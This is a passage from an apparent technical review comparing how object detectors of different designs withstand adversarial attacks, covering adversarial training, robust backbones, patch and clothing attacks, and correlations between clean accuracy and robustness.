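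The results disagree mainly on DINO. The version with a large Swin backbone lost at most about 40 percent of its AP50 to transferred whole-image attacks. The version in PADetBench, which has a ResNet-50 backbone and trained for only 12 epochs, lost 70 percent. The attacks and images differ, so this isn't a controlled test of the backbone. Still, DINO's head is an unlikely source of the robustness seen earlier, which more likely came from the Swin backbone, the model's size or its training.

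Whole-image perturbations optimised on the victim detector push nearly all detectors' scores too close to zero to rank. Patch attacks leave clearer differences, such as YOLO-World's low failure rate. But the mixed results of RT-DETRv2 and YOLO26s show no advantage for transformers under patch attacks either.

### From the simulator to the street

Rendering a pattern in the CARLA simulator captures angle, distance and weather, which greatly affect how well attacks work. When Lian and colleagues removed rain, snow, fog, darkness and distant cameras, several attacks on YOLOv7 became noticeably stronger. A simulator doesn't capture errors in printed colours, the way cloth hangs on a moving person or a particular camera's processing unless someone models them. Liang and colleagues did not print any of their patches.

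The simulated images also differ from the photographs on which the detectors trained. Faster R-CNN scores 77.2 AP50 but only 21.2 mAP on clean PADetBench images, compared with about 58 AP50 and 37 mAP on COCO. It finds the cars easily but rarely draws boxes that closely match the simulator's, perhaps because the simulator defines a car's outline differently.

Lu and colleagues tested whether adversarial patterns that work digitally still work when printed. They optimised three adversarial stop signs against Faster R-CNN, and all three reliably fooled it when inserted into video. They then printed the patterns, stuck them to a real sign and drove past with a camera. Two of the printed signs fooled the detector only occasionally. The third, which had a much more extreme pattern, worked better, though they note that poor contrast with a tree behind the sign may have helped. The experiment covers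 only one detector design.

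## Adversarial training with the design varied and the rest held fixed

After ordinary training, strong white-box attacks push Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR so close to zero that their scores can't be ranked. Adversarial training raises the attacked scores enough to compare the designs. The trainer attacks the detector throughout training and teaches it to find the objects anyway:

$$\theta=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}_d\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

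The inner maximisation is a white-box attack on the detector $f$ with its current weights $\theta$. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images.

Li and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison. They adversarially trained these three detectors with the same recipe, then repeated the three 20-step PGD attacks they had used on the undefended versions. One attack targeted the classification loss, one the box loss and one a weighted combination of the two, all using each detector's own gradients. They also re-tested three earlier defences, one of which failed badly.

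### RobustDet and the attack's step size

Adversarial training usually makes a detector much less accurate on clean images. Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, report that an earlier method, MTD, reduced SSD's clean AP50 on PASCAL VOC from 77.5 to 48.0. They traced this to a conflict between clean and attacked images. Training a defended SSD for a few steps on attacked images raised its loss on most clean images, and vice versa.

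Their detector, RobustDet, therefore uses different convolution weights for clean and attacked images. A small network, the discriminator, looks at the image first and produces probabilities $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_M$. These mix $M$ stored sets of weights into the one that the detector uses:

$$\theta=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\pi_i\,\theta_i$$

An extra training loss pushes apart the discriminator's outputs for clean and attacked images. In its designers' tests, RobustDet scored 75.4 AP50 on clean VOC images and 41.5 under a 20-step PGD attack on the classification loss with a budget of 8. MTD scored 29.1 under the same attack. RobustDet also remained robust when they varied the number of PGD steps between 5 and 20.

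This defended SSD fell to 0.7 when Li and colleagues attacked the released model with a step size of 2 instead of 8, compared with 1.3 for an SSD with no defence. The box attack reduced the defended SSD to 3.9, although its designers had reported 45.2.

The discriminator worked only against large perturbations, and several small updates evaded it. The large steps in the original test probably left an easily recognisable pattern. An attacker who takes smaller steps can look for a perturbation that fools both the discriminator and the detector. Once the discriminator classifies the image as clean, RobustDet presumably uses weights that are no more robust than an ordinary SSD's. Varying the number of steps could not reveal this, because every version of the test used the same large step size.

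*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still repeats the original claim, describing RobustDet as more accurate than MTD and another defence, CWAT, on both clean and attacked images. Under the finer attack, MTD and CWAT kept about 20 AP50 on SSD, so they provide some protection, but neither did noticeably better than plain adversarial training, which kept 20.7. MTD and CWAT differ from plain adversarial training mainly in the loss they use to generate training images, and that choice seems to matter little.

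### Starting from a robust backbone

All three defences started from a backbone pretrained on clean ImageNet photographs and introduced attacked images only during detection training. Li and colleagues suspected that this was too late. Adversarial training needs a lot of data, and their VOC training set has only 16,551 images, while ImageNet has more than a million.

Their recipe begins with a backbone already adversarially trained as an ImageNet classifier. They then train the whole detector on attacked images with the AdamW optimiser, but give the backbone a tenth of the usual learning rate so that it keeps its robustness. The detector's structure stays the same.

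To save time they used FreeAT, a shortcut for the inner maximisation. Ordinary adversarial training runs several attack steps for each update of the weights. FreeAT computes the gradients for the pixels and the weights in a single backward pass and updates both. It repeats this four times on each batch and carries the perturbation over to the next. It also divides the number of epochs by four, so the total computation is close to that of standard training. Full adversarial training with ten PGD steps took far longer and made Faster R-CNN about equally robust, with 32.4 AP50 under the classification attack against 32.2 for FreeAT.

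On VOC, replacing plain adversarial training with the recipe raised Faster R-CNN's AP50 from 19.0 to 32.2 under the classification attack and from 58.5 to 69.7 on clean images. Without any defence, it scores 80.4 on clean images, so its clean AP50 is still almost 11 points lower with the recipe. SSD gained less under attack, rising from 20.7 to 25.2. The paper that introduced the recipe links Faster R-CNN's larger gain to its higher input resolution, so comparing these two detectors is a poor test of two-stage against one-stage designs.

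The next table shows the effect of each ingredient separately for Faster R-CNN on VOC. A "clean" backbone came from a detector trained on unattacked VOC images, and a "robust" backbone came from adversarial training on ImageNet.

| Starting backbone | Optimiser | Backbone learning rate | Clean AP50 | Class loss | Both, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | SGD | full | 58.5 | 19.0 | 21.8 |
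| Clean | AdamW | full | 54.2 | 20.0 | 22.2 |
| Robust | SGD | full | 64.7 | 29.0 | 31.8 |
| Robust | AdamW | full | 54.2 | 21.2 | 23.8 |
| Robust | AdamW | zero (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 | 32.1 |
| Robust | SGD | one tenth | 67.9 | 31.1 | 33.6 |
| Robust | AdamW | one tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 | 34.4 |

The robust backbone alone adds 10 of the 13 points gained under the classification attack when the detector is trained with SGD, but hardly any with AdamW at the full learning rate. The fast updates seem to erase what the backbone learned on ImageNet, even though the detector is trained on attacked images throughout.

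A frozen backbone learns nothing from the detection data, yet the detector keeps 30.0 AP50, within about two points of the best result. Most of the detector's robustness therefore comes from the ImageNet stage.

When Li and colleagues extended adversarial training from a clean backbone to ten times its usual length, the benefit levelled off far below the recipe's result. This suggests that the recipe's gain doesn't come only from more computing, even though a robust backbone takes three or four times as long to pretrain as an ordinary one. Several robust backbones are free to download.

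### Three heads under one recipe

To compare designs, Li and colleagues switched to COCO and a budget of 4. They trained Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone and nearly the same settings. In the table of AP50 scores, "old" is adversarial training from a clean backbone and "new" is their recipe.

| Detector | Clean, old | Clean, new | Class loss, old | Class loss, new | Box loss, old | Box loss, new | Both, old | Both, new |
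|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 41.2 | 49.3 | 18.6 | 25.5 | 33.7 | 40.5 | 22.1 | 29.3 |
| FCOS | 35.6 | 46.6 | 17.7 | 25.2 | 33.9 | 44.4 | 16.6 | 24.0 |
| DN-DETR | 44.8 | 49.1 | 18.4 | 27.7 | 43.6 | 43.8 | 17.5 | 27.4 |

The recipe helps every design, by 7 to 9 points under the classification attack. DN-DETR scores about two points higher than the others under that attack and loses the smallest share of its clean score, 44 percent against 46 for FCOS and 48 for Faster R-CNN. These leads are small, and with only one figure for each combination, they could easily be partly due to chance.

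Li and colleagues conclude that the head may not be critical once the backbone is robust. Under the classification attack, though, the heads already scored within a point of each other without a robust backbone. The gap is wider under the third attack, where Faster R-CNN scores 29.3 and FCOS scores 24.0. Faster R-CNN's lead has little practical value, because an attacker with its weights would choose the classification attack and reduce its score to 25.5.

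Under attack, DN-DETR remains the most accurate of the three detectors on large objects. Its mAP on them falls from 49.6 to 26.7, while Faster R-CNN and FCOS both fall from about 41 to about 22. On small objects, all three drop to between 5 and 7 mAP. This follows the pattern on clean images, where DN-DETR, which uses features at only one resolution, is also best on large objects and worst on small ones. In all three detectors, the attack mainly causes missed objects and false detections in the background.

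### Exchanging the backbone

Li and colleagues then replaced ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional backbone of similar size. As an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, ConvNeXt-T has 48.8 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, compared with 36.4 percent for ResNet-50. The table gives AP50 with ConvNeXt-T and, in brackets, the gain over ResNet-50.

| Detector with ConvNeXt-T | Clean | Class loss | Box loss | Both, weighted |
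|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 55.4 (+6.1) | 32.4 (+6.9) | 46.4 (+5.9) | 35.9 (+6.6) |
| FCOS | 53.8 (+7.2) | 31.7 (+6.5) | 50.8 (+6.4) | 30.4 (+6.4) |
| DN-DETR | 52.0 (+2.9) | 32.0 (+4.3) | 47.4 (+3.6) | 30.9 (+3.5) |

Under the classification attack, changing the backbone makes a difference of 4.3 to 6.9 points. The gap between the best and worst heads is 2.5 points on ResNet-50 and 0.7 on ConvNeXt-T. This result best supports the claim that the backbone matters more than the head.

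The results under the other attacks support it less well. Under the weighted attack on both losses, the heads differ by 5.3 points on ResNet-50 and 5.5 on ConvNeXt-T, about as much as the average gain from the new backbone. Under the box attack, the heads differ by about 4 points, and the new backbone adds 5.3 on average.

As with AFOG's variants, the lowest of the three scores is the fairer basis for comparison. On ResNet-50, those scores are 25.5 for Faster R-CNN, 24.0 for FCOS and 27.4 for DN-DETR. On ConvNeXt-T, they are 32.4, 30.4 and 30.9. Switching from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-T raises the score by 3.5 to 6.9 points, while changing the head shifts it by at most 3.4. The claim that the backbone matters more than the head still holds, but by a smaller margin than under the classification attack. The best head is DN-DETR on ResNet-50 and Faster R-CNN on ConvNeXt-T, so the comparison gives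 no consistent reason to prefer or avoid a transformer head.

Part of the backbone's effect comes from its pretraining. A ConvNeXt-T with weaker adversarial pretraining keeps 44.4 percent accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, and detectors built on it score 2.2 to 3.1 points lower under the classification attack than those built on the stronger version. With the weaker version, DN-DETR scores 28.9, only 1.2 points higher than with ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 and the two ConvNeXts came from three different research groups, so switching from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-T changed the training as well as the architecture.

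The test was also uneven, because Li and colleagues chose a second backbone already known to be more robust as a classifier but had no similar reason to expect one head to be more robust than another. Two backbones that were equally robust as classifiers might have differed as little as the heads did. Both backbones are convolutional, so the experiment can't show how the Swin backbones of GLIP and the larger DINO would compare after the same training.

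#### Moving computation from the head to the backbone

If the backbone matters more than the head, a designer should be able to shrink the head and enlarge the backbone instead. Li and colleagues tried this by adding three blocks to ConvNeXt-T. To compensate, they narrowed the heads of Faster R-CNN and FCOS and removed three of the six encoder layers from DN-DETR.

All three detectors improved slightly under every attack and ran at least as fast as before. Under the classification attack, Faster R-CNN gained 0.9 points, FCOS 1.6 and DN-DETR 0.8. Clean scores also rose by about a point, so the change made the detectors slightly better in general, not specifically more robust. In DN-DETR, half of the encoder's attention layers can be removed without any loss of robustness if the backbone is made deeper.

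The backbone may be important because a perturbation grows as it passes through the layers of a network, so it is easier to suppress early. An experiment to test this explanation used a ResNet-50 classifier for 100 ImageNet classes, with the network split into a shallow and a deep half of about the same number of weights. Adversarial training of the shallow half alone gave 38.6 percent accuracy under PGD, against 9.9 percent for the deep half alone. The result fits the explanation, although the experiment involved no detection head.

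#### Transfer between defended detectors

Li and colleagues also tested each defended detector on adversarial images made against the others. Faster R-CNN with ConvNeXt-T scored 36.3 AP50 on images made against FCOS with the same backbone, and between 41.0 and 42.6 on images made against the three ResNet-50 detectors. Sharing a backbone helped the attacker in this case, as it often did with undefended detectors.

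Sharing a backbone helped the attack much less against DN-DETR with ResNet-50. That detector kept about 34 AP50 on adversarial images made with the other two ResNet-50 detectors and between 35.3 and 35.9 on those made with the ConvNeXt detectors. Attacks using its own gradients reduced its AP50 to 27.7. An attacker who knew only its backbone would therefore have gained less than two points.

### Patches and printed clothing

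The three heads differ much more under attacks that someone could carry out in front of a camera. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same recipe and a new training method against patches and adversarial clothing. For half of the objects in a training image, the new method places a square patch at a random position inside the object's box. It divides each patch into small tiles, 64 in the main experiments, and perturbs only the half of the tiles with the largest gradients. It also adds a faint perturbation, limited to 4 per pixel, to the whole image.

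The table gives AP50 for detecting people. AdvPatch puts an optimised patch on photographs of people. AdvTexture covers the clothing of a computer-rendered person with a repeating pattern, and AdvCaT does the same with a camouflage pattern. The attacker had full access to every detector.

| Detector | Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
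| Faster R-CNN | robust-backbone recipe | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| FCOS | ordinary | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | robust-backbone recipe | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS | PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | ordinary | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR | robust-backbone recipe | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

Under the robust-backbone recipe, Faster R-CNN still detects many people in adversarial clothing and DN-DETR detects practically none, even though DN-DETR was slightly ahead in the whole-image results. The recipe also made FCOS worse against AdvPatch, lowering its score from 53.9 to 29.9. Robustness to small changes across the image evidently does not guarantee robustness to a large change in one place. *LipSSD* (2026) notes that adversarial training of detectors depends on the attack, budget and loss used, which may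 limit its value against other attacks or on other architectures.

After PBCAT training, DN-DETR does badly against AdvTexture and well against AdvCaT, while FCOS does the opposite, so it would be premature to conclude that transformer heads are less robust to clothing attacks. Each attack optimises a pattern over many scenes, so a lucky or unlucky optimisation could change the results substantially. PBCAT also used patches half as strong for FCOS and DN-DETR as for Faster R-CNN, which makes its results less comparable across designs.

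When Li, Zhu and colleagues optimised a small patch separately for each object in COCO images, the detectors' scores were much closer. With the robust-backbone recipe, FCOS scored 26.7, Faster R-CNN 31.7 and DN-DETR 32.0.

PBCAT depends heavily on its faint whole-image perturbation. A Faster R-CNN trained on patches alone scored 35.4 AP50 under AdvPatch and less than 2 under both clothing attacks. Adding the whole-image perturbation raised the AdvPatch score to 72.8 and the clothing scores to about 20 and 25. None of ten other defences, most of which try to remove patches or suppress their effects, scored above 6 against the clothing attacks.

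### Training on a mixture of finished attacks

Winter and colleagues tested which attacks provide the best training images by fine-tuning COCO-trained YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN detectors on VOC images altered by the attacks in their benchmark. A mixture of strong attacks with different aims worked best. The table gives AP50 for YOLOv3. In the last row, three quarters of the training images came from OSFD, which distorts features, and one quarter from EBAD, which changes labels.

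| Fine-tuned on | Clean | CAA, 30 | EBAD, 50 | OSFD | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| CAA, 30 | 72.2 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 66.8 |
| EBAD, 50 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| OSFD and EBAD, 50 | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

A detector trained on only OSFD or only EBAD remains vulnerable to the other attack. A detector trained on a mixture of the two nearly matches each single-attack detector on its own attack and loses less than three points on clean images. Diluting the training set with clean images, so that only a quarter of the images carried CAA perturbations, raised the score on clean images by about two points but lowered the score under OSFD from 53.0 to 23.0.

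These scores are far higher than the 32.2 AP50 of the Faster R-CNN trained with the robust-backbone recipe, but they come from an easier test. Winter and colleagues prepared the attacked training images in advance, whereas FreeAT keeps updating the perturbation as the detector learns. They also appear to have tested on images made to attack the original weights, as in their test of clean fine-tuning. The OSFD-trained YOLOv3 scores higher on images from the weaker version of CAA (73.9) than on clean ones (73.5), which would be unlikely if the attack had been rerun on the defended weights.

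The mixture therefore seems to teach a detector to cope with several known kinds of perturbation, but an attacker who computed a new one on the defended detector might do much better, as happened with RobustDet. The experiments cover only YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, so they don't show whether a detection transformer would benefit more or less from the same training.

### Matched training in classification and the gap for GLIP

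Image classification researchers also debate whether vision transformers are more robust than convolutional networks. They often train the two with different schedules, data augmentation and pretraining data, any of which could make attention appear to improve robustness. Only a comparison with matched training can separate the effect of the architecture from the effects of these differences.

In Li and colleagues' ConvNeXt experiments, a better adversarial training recipe raised the same network's ImageNet accuracy under attack by 4.4 points, more than a third of the total gap between ConvNeXt-T and ResNet-50. Much of the rest may come from ConvNeXt's newer design, including larger filters and fewer activation functions. None of it comes from attention, so a convolutional network can become considerably more robust without becoming a transformer. Nazeri and colleagues likewise found that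 the weaknesses of undefended DETR were consistent with those of both convolutional detectors and transformer classifiers.

None of these detector experiments included GLIP or Grounding DINO, and the nearest work is on CLIP. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes TeCoA, which fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on attacked images, as the first such defence for recognising classes without task-specific training. Fine-tuning with labels reduces CLIP's accuracy on ordinary images, so a later method, FARE, fine-tunes without labels. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists FARE as Robust CLIP and says it aims to let systems built on the encoder inherit its robustness.

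The frozen-backbone result on Faster R-CNN suggests that a detector can inherit robustness from its backbone. This would be harder with GLIP, whose backbone is trained at length on millions of images with boxes and captions. In the Faster R-CNN experiments, a learning rate that was too high removed most of the backbone's advantage within 24 epochs, even when the detector was trained on attacked images. A robust Swin backbone might lose its robustness during GLIP's clean pretraining unless the trainer froze it, updated it more slowly or attacked the images at that stage too. Attacking millions of images would take a lot of compute and would still leave the text prompt undefended.

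## Whether higher clean accuracy goes with greater robustness

Newer detectors score higher on clean images and usually lose less accuracy to perturbations made using older ones. This might suggest that accuracy brings robustness, which could mean that more accurate detectors score higher under attack, that they lose a smaller share of their accuracy, or that raising a detector's clean accuracy makes it more robust.

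Detectors with higher clean accuracy can also have higher accuracy under attack without having smaller relative drops. If every detector lost the same share of its score, clean accuracy would perfectly predict accuracy under attack, but the relative drop would be the same for all of them. Even if more accurate detectors did have smaller drops, the reason might be their larger backbones, in which case raising accuracy in some other way might not improve robustness.

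### Effective robustness

A detector's effective robustness is its accuracy under attack minus the accuracy one would expect from its clean score. Nguyen and colleagues adapt the measure from research on natural changes in images for classifiers:

$$\rho_{\text{eff}}(f)=\text{perf}_{\text{adv}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{perf}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is a curve, fitted to many models, that gives the typical attacked score at each clean score. One detector gives only one point, which can't show what is typical, and with two we can't tell which is unusual.

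For the OSFD images that Winter and colleagues made on YOLOv3, DINO's effective robustness depends heavily on which models are used to fit the line. A straight line fitted to FCOS, Faster R-CNN, DETR, Mask R-CNN and YOLOX predicts an AP50 of about 15 under attack for a detector with DINO's clean AP50 of 89.6. DINO kept about 65, so its effective robustness is about 50 points. Including DINO in the fit raises the prediction to about 39 and lowers its effective robustness to about 27. With so few detectors, a rank correlation is safer because it doesn't assume any particular curve.

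### Rank correlations under transferred images

Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ replaces each score with its position in the list, then measures how far the two lists disagree:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between detector $i$'s positions in the two lists, and $n$ is the number of detectors. The result is 1 if the orders match, −1 if one reverses the other and near 0 if they are unrelated. Tied detectors each get the average of their positions, and ties require a small correction, which the values below include.

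The next table gives the correlation between clean AP50 and relative drop for the attacks in Winter and colleagues' benchmark. A negative value means more accurate detectors tended to lose a smaller share of their AP50. The calculation leaves out each attack's own surrogates.

| Attack (surrogate) | Detectors | Correlation with relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| OSFD (YOLOv3) | 6 | −1.00 |
| CAA, 30 (YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN) | 5 | −0.90 |
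| EBAD, 30 (YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN) | 5 | −0.90 |
| OSFD (Faster R-CNN) | 6 | −0.66 |
| Phantom Sponges (YOLOv3) | 6 | −0.37 |
| OSFD (Mask R-CNN) | 6 | −0.23 |

When OSFD attacks are crafted on YOLOv3, the other six detectors rank in exactly the same order by clean accuracy as by robustness. The drop in score is largest for FCOS, which has the lowest clean score, and smallest for DINO, which has the highest. Only one of the 720 possible orders of six detectors gives this exact match, so it would be an unlikely coincidence for a single attack chosen in advance.

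But the order is perfect partly because YOLOv3, which has the lowest clean score of the seven detectors, is missing. When Faster R-CNN or Mask R-CNN was the OSFD surrogate, YOLOv3 lost less than most of the more accurate detectors. The figures also depend heavily on DINO. Leaving it out of the last row changes the correlation from −0.23 to 0.36.

The detectors aren't independent observations either. FCOS, Faster R-CNN and DETR all use ResNet-50, and their clean scores are within 1.4 points of each other. The perfect correlation therefore comes from only four types of backbone.

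#### Nineteen unseen detectors

Nguyen and colleagues tested more detectors with a weaker attack. They print clean scores for only two of them, but the others can be calculated from the published percentage drops, as with the large GLIP. Across the 19 detectors that were neither among the four surrogates nor queried by EBAD, clean AP50 correlates at 0.94 with AP50 under attack and at −0.64 with the relative drop.

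The 0.94 correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the attack removed at most 28 percent of any detector's score while the clean scores ranged from about 45 to 78, so the attacked scores largely kept the clean order. Clean accuracy also correlates with the relative drop almost as strongly under random noise (−0.55) as under the attack (−0.64). Much of what accuracy predicts here may therefore be tolerance of any disturbance.

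Seven of the 19 detectors have a ResNet or ResNeXt backbone, and among them the correlation between clean accuracy and relative drop is only −0.14. Clean accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of which of these older designs will have a smaller drop. It mainly distinguishes them from RTMDet, GLIP and Grounding DINO.

### Rank correlations under AFOG

Results for AFOG, the white-box attack by Yahn and colleagues, allow the same calculation for 12 detection transformers. In the table, position 1 is the lowest score. The third and fourth columns use each detector's mAP under AFOG itself, and the last two use its lowest mAP across AFOG and AFOG's vanishing and fabrication variants. An asterisk marks a detector with DINO's head.

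| Detector | Clean position | Position under AFOG | $d^2$ | Position by lowest score | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 10.5 | 90.25 |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 12 | 100 |
| Deformable DETR | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.25 |
| ResNet-50* | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.25 |
| AlignDETR | 5 | 11 | 36 | 2 | 9 |
| ViTDet* | 6 | 1 | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| ConvNeXt* | 7 | 2 | 25 | 5 | 4 |
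| Swin-L* | 8 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| InternImage* | 9 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| FocalNet* | 10 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| EVA* | 11 | 10 | 1 | 10.5 | 0.25 |
| DETA | 12 | 12 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Sum | | | 110 | | 252 |

For AFOG itself, the formula gives

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\times110}{12\times143}\approx0.62$$

and the correction for ties lowers this to 0.61. The correlation with the relative drop is −0.57. Both suggest that more accurate transformers hold up somewhat better, but the pattern depends on the three most accurate models. Among the other nine, the correlation between clean and remaining mAP is only 0.28.

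The link between clean accuracy and robustness almost disappears when each detector faces the attack variant that damages it most, with a correlation of 0.12 for remaining mAP and −0.08 for the relative drop. This result also depends heavily on the two original DETRs, which have the lowest clean scores but are among the three best detectors under their worst attack. Without them, the correlation for remaining mAP rises to 0.86.

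The seven detectors with DINO's head allow a better-controlled comparison because they differ mainly in their backbones. Their clean mAP has a correlation of 0.93 with their lowest score under attack, which ranges only from 0.9 for ViTDet to 4.1 for EVA. A better backbone may therefore help slightly, but all seven are still nearly useless under their worst attacks.

### YOLOv3 with MobileNet

YOLOv3 with a MobileNet-V2 backbone, the least accurate detector in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, breaks the pattern most clearly. Its clean AP50 is about 45.5, judging by its published drops. In the test of surrogate and victim pairs, it lost the most to white-box attacks (43.4 percent) and the least to transferred attacks (4.4 percent).

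In that test, more accurate detectors seem more robust to white-box attacks but not to transfer attacks. Across the seven detectors, clean AP50 has a correlation of −0.89 with the white-box drop and 0.14 with the mean transfer drop. The two drops have a correlation of only −0.18 with each other. The −0.89 may be due more to EBAD than to the detectors, since EBAD is far from the strongest white-box attack.

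MobileNet was also an exception among the 19 unseen detectors. Leaving it out strengthens the correlation between clean accuracy and relative drop from −0.64 to −0.82. Its transfer losses may have been small because none of the surrogates in that test used a MobileNet backbone. MobileNet also lost only 2.4 percent to random noise, less than any other detector except the large GLIP.

Even so, it scored lower than Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 on attacked images made with four surrogate models (about 41.2 AP50 versus about 46.1), although Faster R-CNN had a much larger relative drop.

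### What else changes as accuracy rises

More accurate detectors tend to be larger, newer, trained for longer and pretrained on more data. Any of these could explain a smaller drop in mAP under attack. In Yahn and colleagues' table, parameter count has a correlation of 0.87 with clean mAP, so their effects are hard to separate. Parameter count alone predicts mAP under the AFOG attack less well than clean mAP does (correlations of 0.37 and 0.61).

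In the RTMDet family, clean AP50 rises from about 57.9 for the tiny version to 70.4 for the extra-large one, but the relative drop under the four-surrogate attack shrinks by only 2.5 points.

Two detectors with almost the same clean accuracy can lose very different shares of it under the same attack. RetinaNet with ResNet-101 scores about 57.6 on clean images, close to the tiny RTMDet, but loses 23.1 percent of that score, nearly twice the share RTMDet loses. Clean accuracy can't explain this difference. The two detectors also differ in backbone, training recipe, release date and similarity to the surrogate models, one of which, FCOS, is closely related to RetinaNet.

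Nguyen and colleagues call for research to separate these causes. Their own comparison can't do this because the newer detectors differ from the older ones in several ways at once. Testing the causal claim requires changing one factor at a time and checking whether accuracy and robustness change together.

### Adversarial training within one design

Higher clean accuracy goes with lower robustness when detectors differ in their adversarial training. Winter and colleagues fine-tuned the same YOLOv3 on six sets of images, one clean and five attacked. The table gives AP50 on clean images and under the stronger version of CAA.

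| Fine-tuned on | Clean | CAA, 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75.8 | 17.1 |
| EBAD, 10 | 75.4 | 38.1 |
| Phantom Sponges | 74.1 | 35.4 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 |
| CAA, 30 | 72.2 | 66.3 |
| EBAD, 50 | 68.7 | 66.8 |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.94. Raising EBAD's budget from 10 to 50 during training lowered clean accuracy by 6.7 points and raised accuracy under CAA by 28.7 points. The gains may not hold against new attacks, and the detector would still have lower clean accuracy.

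This is partly because a detector can use faint patterns that an attacker can easily reverse. For example, a detector might recognise a bus partly by a thousand pixels that are each 2 units brighter than their surroundings. On clean images these pixels are good evidence, because their small contributions add up. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 4 units can make them all 2 units darker than their surroundings, so that they become evidence against a bus. Adversarial training teaches the detector to rely less on such patterns, so it loses some information that was useful on clean images.

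Clean accuracy and robustness can rise together as a defence improves, even though adding a defence lowers clean accuracy somewhat. Li and colleagues' robust-backbone recipe raised both clean and attacked accuracy compared with plain adversarial training. Across their seven adversarially trained versions of Faster R-CNN, clean AP50 has a correlation of 0.85 with AP50 under the classification attack. An undefended Faster R-CNN has a higher clean score than any of them, but its score falls almost to zero under attack.

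### Natural shifts in COCO-O

Detectors also encounter unusual images that are not designed to fool them. In *COCO-O*, Mao, Chen and colleagues collected 6,782 such images, which show objects from COCO's 80 classes in bad weather and in paintings, handicrafts, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. Researchers can test any COCO-trained detector on them without retraining it.

Mao and colleagues fitted a line to 11 classic detectors and used its slope to define effective robustness:

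$$\text{ER}(f)=\text{mAP}_{\text{COCO-O}}(f)-0.45\times\text{mAP}_{\text{COCO}}(f)$$

This formula has no constant term, so effective robustness is positive exactly when a detector keeps more than 45 percent of its clean mAP. Its sign therefore gives no information beyond the relative drop. Its size also depends on clean accuracy, because the same percentage of a higher clean mAP is more points. The table shows detectors with ordinary training.

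| Detector | Backbone | COCO mAP | COCO-O mAP | Relative drop | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 37.4 | 16.4 | 56% | −0.41 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101 | 41.2 | 20.0 | 51% | +1.44 |
| Faster R-CNN | Swin-T | 42.5 | 21.1 | 50% | +1.94 |
| Faster R-CNN | PVTv2-B2 | 45.6 | 24.9 | 45% | +4.33 |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 36.5 | 16.6 | 55% | +0.18 |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 36.6 | 16.7 | 54% | +0.25 |
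| DETR | ResNet-50 | 42.0 | 17.1 | 59% | −1.82 |
| Deformable DETR | ResNet-50 | 44.5 | 18.5 | 58% | −1.49 |

When both use ResNet-50, DETR scores higher than Faster R-CNN on COCO and COCO-O, but most of its lead disappears on COCO-O, so its effective robustness is lower. Mao and colleagues suspect that DETR's learned queries and one-to-one matching depend too heavily on the training images, but say the exact reason is unknown.

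Replacing the backbone of Faster R-CNN helped much more than replacing its head. Four alternative head designs changed effective robustness by about one point at most, while PVTv2, a transformer backbone, raised it by 4.7 points. But in RetinaNet, the transformer Swin-T and the convolutional ResNeXt-101 performed practically the same, at +1.92 and +1.93.

#### Changing one ingredient at a time

Mao and colleagues also changed only the pretraining of Faster R-CNN's ResNet-50 backbone. With labelled pretraining on the standard ImageNet dataset, the detector scored 37.4 on COCO and 16.4 on COCO-O. Pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet raised the scores to 38.9 and 18.7. SwAV, which learns from ImageNet without labels, raised the COCO score from 37.4 to 38.6 but lowered the COCO-O score from 16.4 to 15.5.

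Training can also raise robustness while lowering clean accuracy. Training a Faster R-CNN on images repainted in other artistic styles lowered its COCO score from 37.4 to 36.1 but raised its COCO-O score from 16.4 to 20.4. Longer training improved clean accuracy without consistently improving effective robustness. Higher clean accuracy therefore doesn't by itself make a detector more robust to natural shifts; the effect on robustness depends on how the designer raises accuracy.

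#### GLIP and open-vocabulary detectors

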